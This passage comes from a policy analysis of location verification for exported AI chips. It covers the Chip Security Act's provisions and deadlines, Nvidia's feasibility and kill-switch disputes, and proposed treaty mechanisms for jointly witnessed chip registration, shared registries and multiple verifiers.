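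CSET recommends making a single entity responsible for knowing where every chip should be, even after several resales, and for noticing when one is missing. That entity could be BIS, a chip designer or a trusted third party. If responsibility instead passed from seller to buyer, a smuggler could be the one required to report the chip missing.

CSET would have regulators hold off on imposing the central system and first let each responsible company choose its own method. Regulators would then use the results to decide whether to require a particular one. This would let the industry test its ideas, but the trial would start with the conflict of interest that the third party is supposed to remove. Companies would probably offer something like Fleet Intelligence during the trial. BIS could reduce the conflict-of-interest problem by inspecting a random sample of sites that had passed.

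According to the study, the system would likely generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but its shortcomings limit its net value.

Avellar and Grunewald also favour timed checks as a first filter, followed by video or site inspections when something looks wrong. They warn that an owner could stage a video inspection or generate false footage with AI. They differ from CSET over inspections by mail, since their plan would have owners send randomly chosen chips to a US embassy. The two positions are compatible in practice, because a mailed chip gives an inspector better evidence than a timed reply, but owners could not mail 100,000 chips to an embassy every week.

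### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties sponsored a matching bill in the House. Congress was close to passing it in early December 2026 as part of the annual defence bill. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported that a senior House Republican released the text on 8 December and that the House could vote that week. The defence bill would also ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months.

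The Chip Security Act would require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad, but that term covers much more than cryptography. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which allows software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanisms, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories". The Commerce Department would decide which to require. Newsroom America lists inspections, company attestations and timed location signals as options. "Attestation" here presumably means a company's own statement, which needs no signature from a chip. The Act could therefore take full effect without any chip responding to a cryptographic challenge.

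Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, compared the March deadlines with those in the original bill:

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Companies must report suspected diversion or tampering | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Commerce must assess stronger mechanisms | 1 year after enactment | 2 years after enactment |
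| Commerce requires the stronger mechanisms | Mandatory | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment |

If the president signed a bill with the March deadlines at the end of 2026, the first mechanisms would be due by the end of 2027. Stronger ones might not be required until the end of 2030, if at all.

Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random. An owner who knew the date could bring chips back for the inspection or remove evidence beforehand. The Commerce Department could fix this when writing the detailed rules.

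The March version lets the Commerce Department keep a record of each exported chip's location and user but does not require one, an omission that is harder to work around. Without such a record, a timed check could show that a chip is in Malaysia, but nobody at BIS would know whether it was supposed to be in Japan.

The threshold for reporting also affects who holds power. The original bill required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The March version requires a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, once there has been reasonable time to repair the mechanism. A chip that stopped responding would therefore lead to a report, even if its seller had no evidence of a crime. This rule is much better for catching smugglers, because their easiest option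 is to keep a diverted chip from responding.

### Can Nvidia do it?

Industry groups have opposed the bill since it appeared. In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and others called its tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a review of their technical feasibility before Congress legislated. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, described the requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

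Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, gave a different account of Nvidia's private position. According to Newsroom America, he told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had said "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection alone would be weak evidence.

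Other evidence supports him on feasibility. Researchers had already demonstrated timed checks on H100s, and 18 days after the interview Nvidia announced location checks for overseas neoclouds. The timing objection has also weakened. Critics of the original 180-day deadline pointed out that major changes to a chip's design take two to three years. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, replied that Nvidia's processors already contained the necessary key. IAPS estimated that a firmware update could take as little as six months, and the March version allows a year.

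The system can still fairly be called untested against owners who try to deceive it. A company can install location software across its customers' servers without knowing how many customers could fool it. The Act could fund outside researchers to attack the system during its first year.

Foster has said he will propose stricter legislation in 2027 that would require advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate, which would be checked before they could connect. This would give whoever ran the verifier far more power than a location check does. The operator could stop a data centre from running by withholding a licence, whereas mistakenly reporting a chip as missing only leads to an inspection.

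### China's complaint about the H20

China raised the question of trust while the first version of the Act was before Congress. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain possible security risks in the H20, a less powerful Hopper chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market under US export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely.

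Nvidia replied that its chips contained no "kill switches" or backdoors, and argued that building them in would be dangerous. It compared them to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in the 1990s, which would have let officials with a copy of the key read private messages. Nvidia contrasted them with optional software that the user controls, such as a program for finding a lost phone.

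Transformer points out that a timed location check needs neither a kill switch nor a backdoor. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that supports the Act, responds similarly to the Clipper comparison. It argues that location software could not read the computations on a chip, and that companies would run the checks themselves and notify the government only after confirming a diversion. The claim about computations is sound as long as the software does no more than its designers describe. The claim about notification doesn't quite fit the March version, which requires a report when a company fails to rule out diversion.

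Nvidia's new rule for neoclouds has also made its 2025 distinction less clear. Fleet Intelligence is software that a customer installs on its own servers, and Nvidia has published the agent's code, so a customer can see what it collects. But a neocloud that wants Nvidia's chips can no longer decline it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* described an earlier requirement that cloud providers join a monitoring programme to become official partners.

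*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that China was still objecting in July 2026, when it denounced the plan to add the three chip measures to the defence bill. China has an obvious interest in opposing export controls, so its complaints do not show that the H20 was unsafe, but they do show how it would probably respond to a verifier in Washington. CSET's third party would be independent of Nvidia, but with a certificate from BIS it would not look independent of the United States. Customers in other countries may also feel uneasy, and some could turn to Huawei if its chips become good enough.

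### Witnessing registration at the factory

A treaty would need a different arrangement because each side would be both an owner and a verifier. For example, a registry under the Chip Security Act would cover only chips that leave the United States, but China would mainly want to know about the ones that stay. Each government would also want evidence that the other's manufacturers had registered every chip.

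They could collect that evidence by registering the chips together. Suppose that governments A and B each have staff and a computer at the end of a packaging line. The procedure could be:

1. A worker puts a finished chip into a test socket that has no network connection.
2. A's computer supplies a random number Nᴀ, and B's supplies Nʙ. The socket sends the chip the combined nonce N = H(Nᴀ ‖ Nʙ).
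3. The chip returns its certificates and a signed report that contains N.
4. Both computers check the answer and record the hash of the chip's identity key beside its serial number.
5. Staff from both sides put a permanent mark on the package.
6. At the end of the day, the two governments compare the number of entries with their own counts of the chips, then sign the list.

Because the nonce depends on both random numbers, neither government could help the manufacturer prepare an answer in advance. The manufacturer also could not register 500 keys from an ordinary server, since every entry requires a chip in the socket. The staff mark each package in case the manufacturer builds a chip with two identity keys and tries to send it through twice. If each test took two seconds, one socket could register 10,000 chips in about five and a half hours.

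Witnesses at the socket would not see chips that bypassed it on their way out of the factory, so the governments would still need to count wafers and monitor the exits. The witnesses also could not tell whether the manufacturer had kept a copy of a private key.

Witnessing is practical because a few factories make most of the world's advanced chips. As of 2023, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made over 90 percent of the most advanced ones, according to CSIS. But China claims Taiwan as its territory, so having Chinese officials at a Taiwanese factory would be politically sensitive for all sides. Staff from a neutral country might be easier to agree on. China would also have to accept foreign witnesses at its own factories.

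The witnesses should record who ordered the chips, and someone should check that the named customer is the real buyer. CSIS reports that Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. A witness on the packaging line would have counted those chips correctly but recorded the front companies as the customers.

### A registry that both sides hold

After registration, each government could keep a full copy of the registry. A change would take effect only when both had signed it. If they stored the entries in a tree of hashes, like a public log, they could confirm that their copies matched by comparing one 32-byte value.

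Requiring two signatures would let either government block the other's new chips by refusing to sign. The treaty could require the refusing government to state a specific objection within a few days, and the chip would then be tested again. If the chip passed, a neutral body's signature could replace the missing one.

Neither government would want to give a rival the addresses of all its data centres, because the rival could use them as a target list in a war. The shared registry could instead hold each chip's key, model and country, with its site recorded only as a hash of the location and a secret random number. When inspectors selected a chip, its government would reveal the site and the random number. The inspectors would then recompute the hash to check that the government had not changed the declared site after learning which chips they had picked. Keeping sites secret conflicts with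 timed checks, because the landmarks would reveal roughly where each chip was. One compromise would be to keep timed checks for civilian sites and rely on inspections for military ones.

### Several verifiers with different interests

Each government could run its own verifier, and a neutral body could run a third. Each would send its own nonces and keep its own list of approved firmware, so none would have to rely on another's tokens. To avoid relying on Nvidia's services as well, they would need their own copies of the reference values and a shared record of revoked keys.

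The verifiers will sometimes disagree, and the treaty needs a rule for that. Suppose each one wrongly flags 0.1 percent of honest chips a month, and their errors are independent. For 100,000 chips, the number of false alarms would be:

| Rule for ordering an inspection | False alarms per month |
|---|---|
| One verifier, acting alone | 100 |
| Any one of three verifiers | About 300 |
| At least two of three verifiers | About 0.3 |

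The last rule would save a lot of work, but it would also let a government protect its own chips by winning over the neutral body. In practice, the verifiers' errors would not be fully independent, since one broken cable could make a site fail every verifier's check.

A graduated response seems better than a vote. If one government's verifier flagged a chip, the chip's owner would have to explain the failure and pass a new check from that same verifier within a few days. If the chip failed again, that government could demand an inspection, even if the chip had passed the other two verifiers' checks. To prevent harassment, the treaty could limit each government to a fixed number of such inspections a year and let it choose which suspicious chips to inspect.
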